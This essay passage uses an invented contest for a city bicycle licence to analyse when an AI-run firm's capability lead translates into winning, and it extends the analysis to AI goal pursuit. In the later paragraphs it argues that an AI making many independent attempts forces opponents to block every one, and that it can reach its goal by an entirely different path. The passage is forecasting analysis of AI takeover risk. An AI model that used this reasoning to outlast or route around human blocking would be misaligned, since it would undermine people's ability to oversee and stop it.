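An invented example shows how these features combine. A city will license one firm to run its bicycle-hire scheme for ten years. One bidder is run entirely by AI, and its rival has a human chief executive and AI engineers. If the contest were like chess and the AI-run firm had an 800-point rating lead, it would win 99% of the time. Each row below adds one feature to those above it and, if that feature changes the lead, gives the remaining lead.

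| Feature added | AI-run firm wins | Rival wins | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lead of 800 points) | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Nobody can forecast ten years of demand well (500) | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Only a slow local trial would show what riders want (400) | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| The rival already owns docking stations (200) | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| A third firm joins the rival (100) | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| A coin toss, such as a close election, settles one case in five | 61% | 39% | 0% |
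| When the rival loses, it gets the award cancelled three times in ten | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| The city judges eleven separate rounds, with a 100-point lead in each | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| The AI-run firm picks a city where the rival has no stations and can't cancel the award (300) | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Losing the first 400 points of its lead lowers the AI-run firm's chance of winning by only 8 percentage points, but losing the next 300 lowers it by 27. Several disadvantages together can therefore change the forecast much less when the lead is very large than when it is moderate. The coin toss and the cancelled awards, by contrast, limit the firm's chance to 63% however large its lead is. The firm can exceed that limit only by choosing a city where the rival can't cancel the award, and even there the coin toss limits its chance to 90%.

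Moves outside the auction could raise or lower the AI-run firm's chance of winning. If the firm tried to buy its rival beforehand and succeeded half the time, its chance would rise from 90% to 95%. If the rival instead persuaded the city three times in ten to bar firms without human managers, the AI-run firm's chance would fall to 63%.

### This contest or the goal behind it

All these figures concern one licence. Suppose the AI-run firm applies to run a bicycle scheme in five cities and has the 43% chance from the table in each. If the results are independent, it has a 94% chance of winning at least one licence, which is enough if it only wants to run a scheme somewhere, but a 1.4% chance of winning all five. Its likelihood of success therefore depends heavily on how many licences it needs, even though its ability is the same in each contest.

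Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, though. If a national court bars AI-run firms, trying more cities won't help. Rivals can also learn from each attempt, and a single defeat may bankrupt the firm. But where an AI can easily make many different attempts, its opponents have to block every one. If the outcomes are independent, someone with a 95% chance of blocking each attempt has only a 36% chance of blocking twenty in a row.

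An AI may also reach its goal without winning the contest an observer had in mind. The last item on Arbital's list of real-world chess moves is getting whatever the win was for "via some entirely different path". The bicycle firm, for example, might sell its software to whichever company gets the licence. When the goal is flexible, "it will get what it wants eventually" is therefore a more plausible forecast than "it will win this contest", but it is much harder to test because it has no date and no single defeat counts against it.

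Winning can also fall short of the goal. Either firm could almost guarantee itself the licence by offering the city more than the scheme will ever earn, but it would then lose money.
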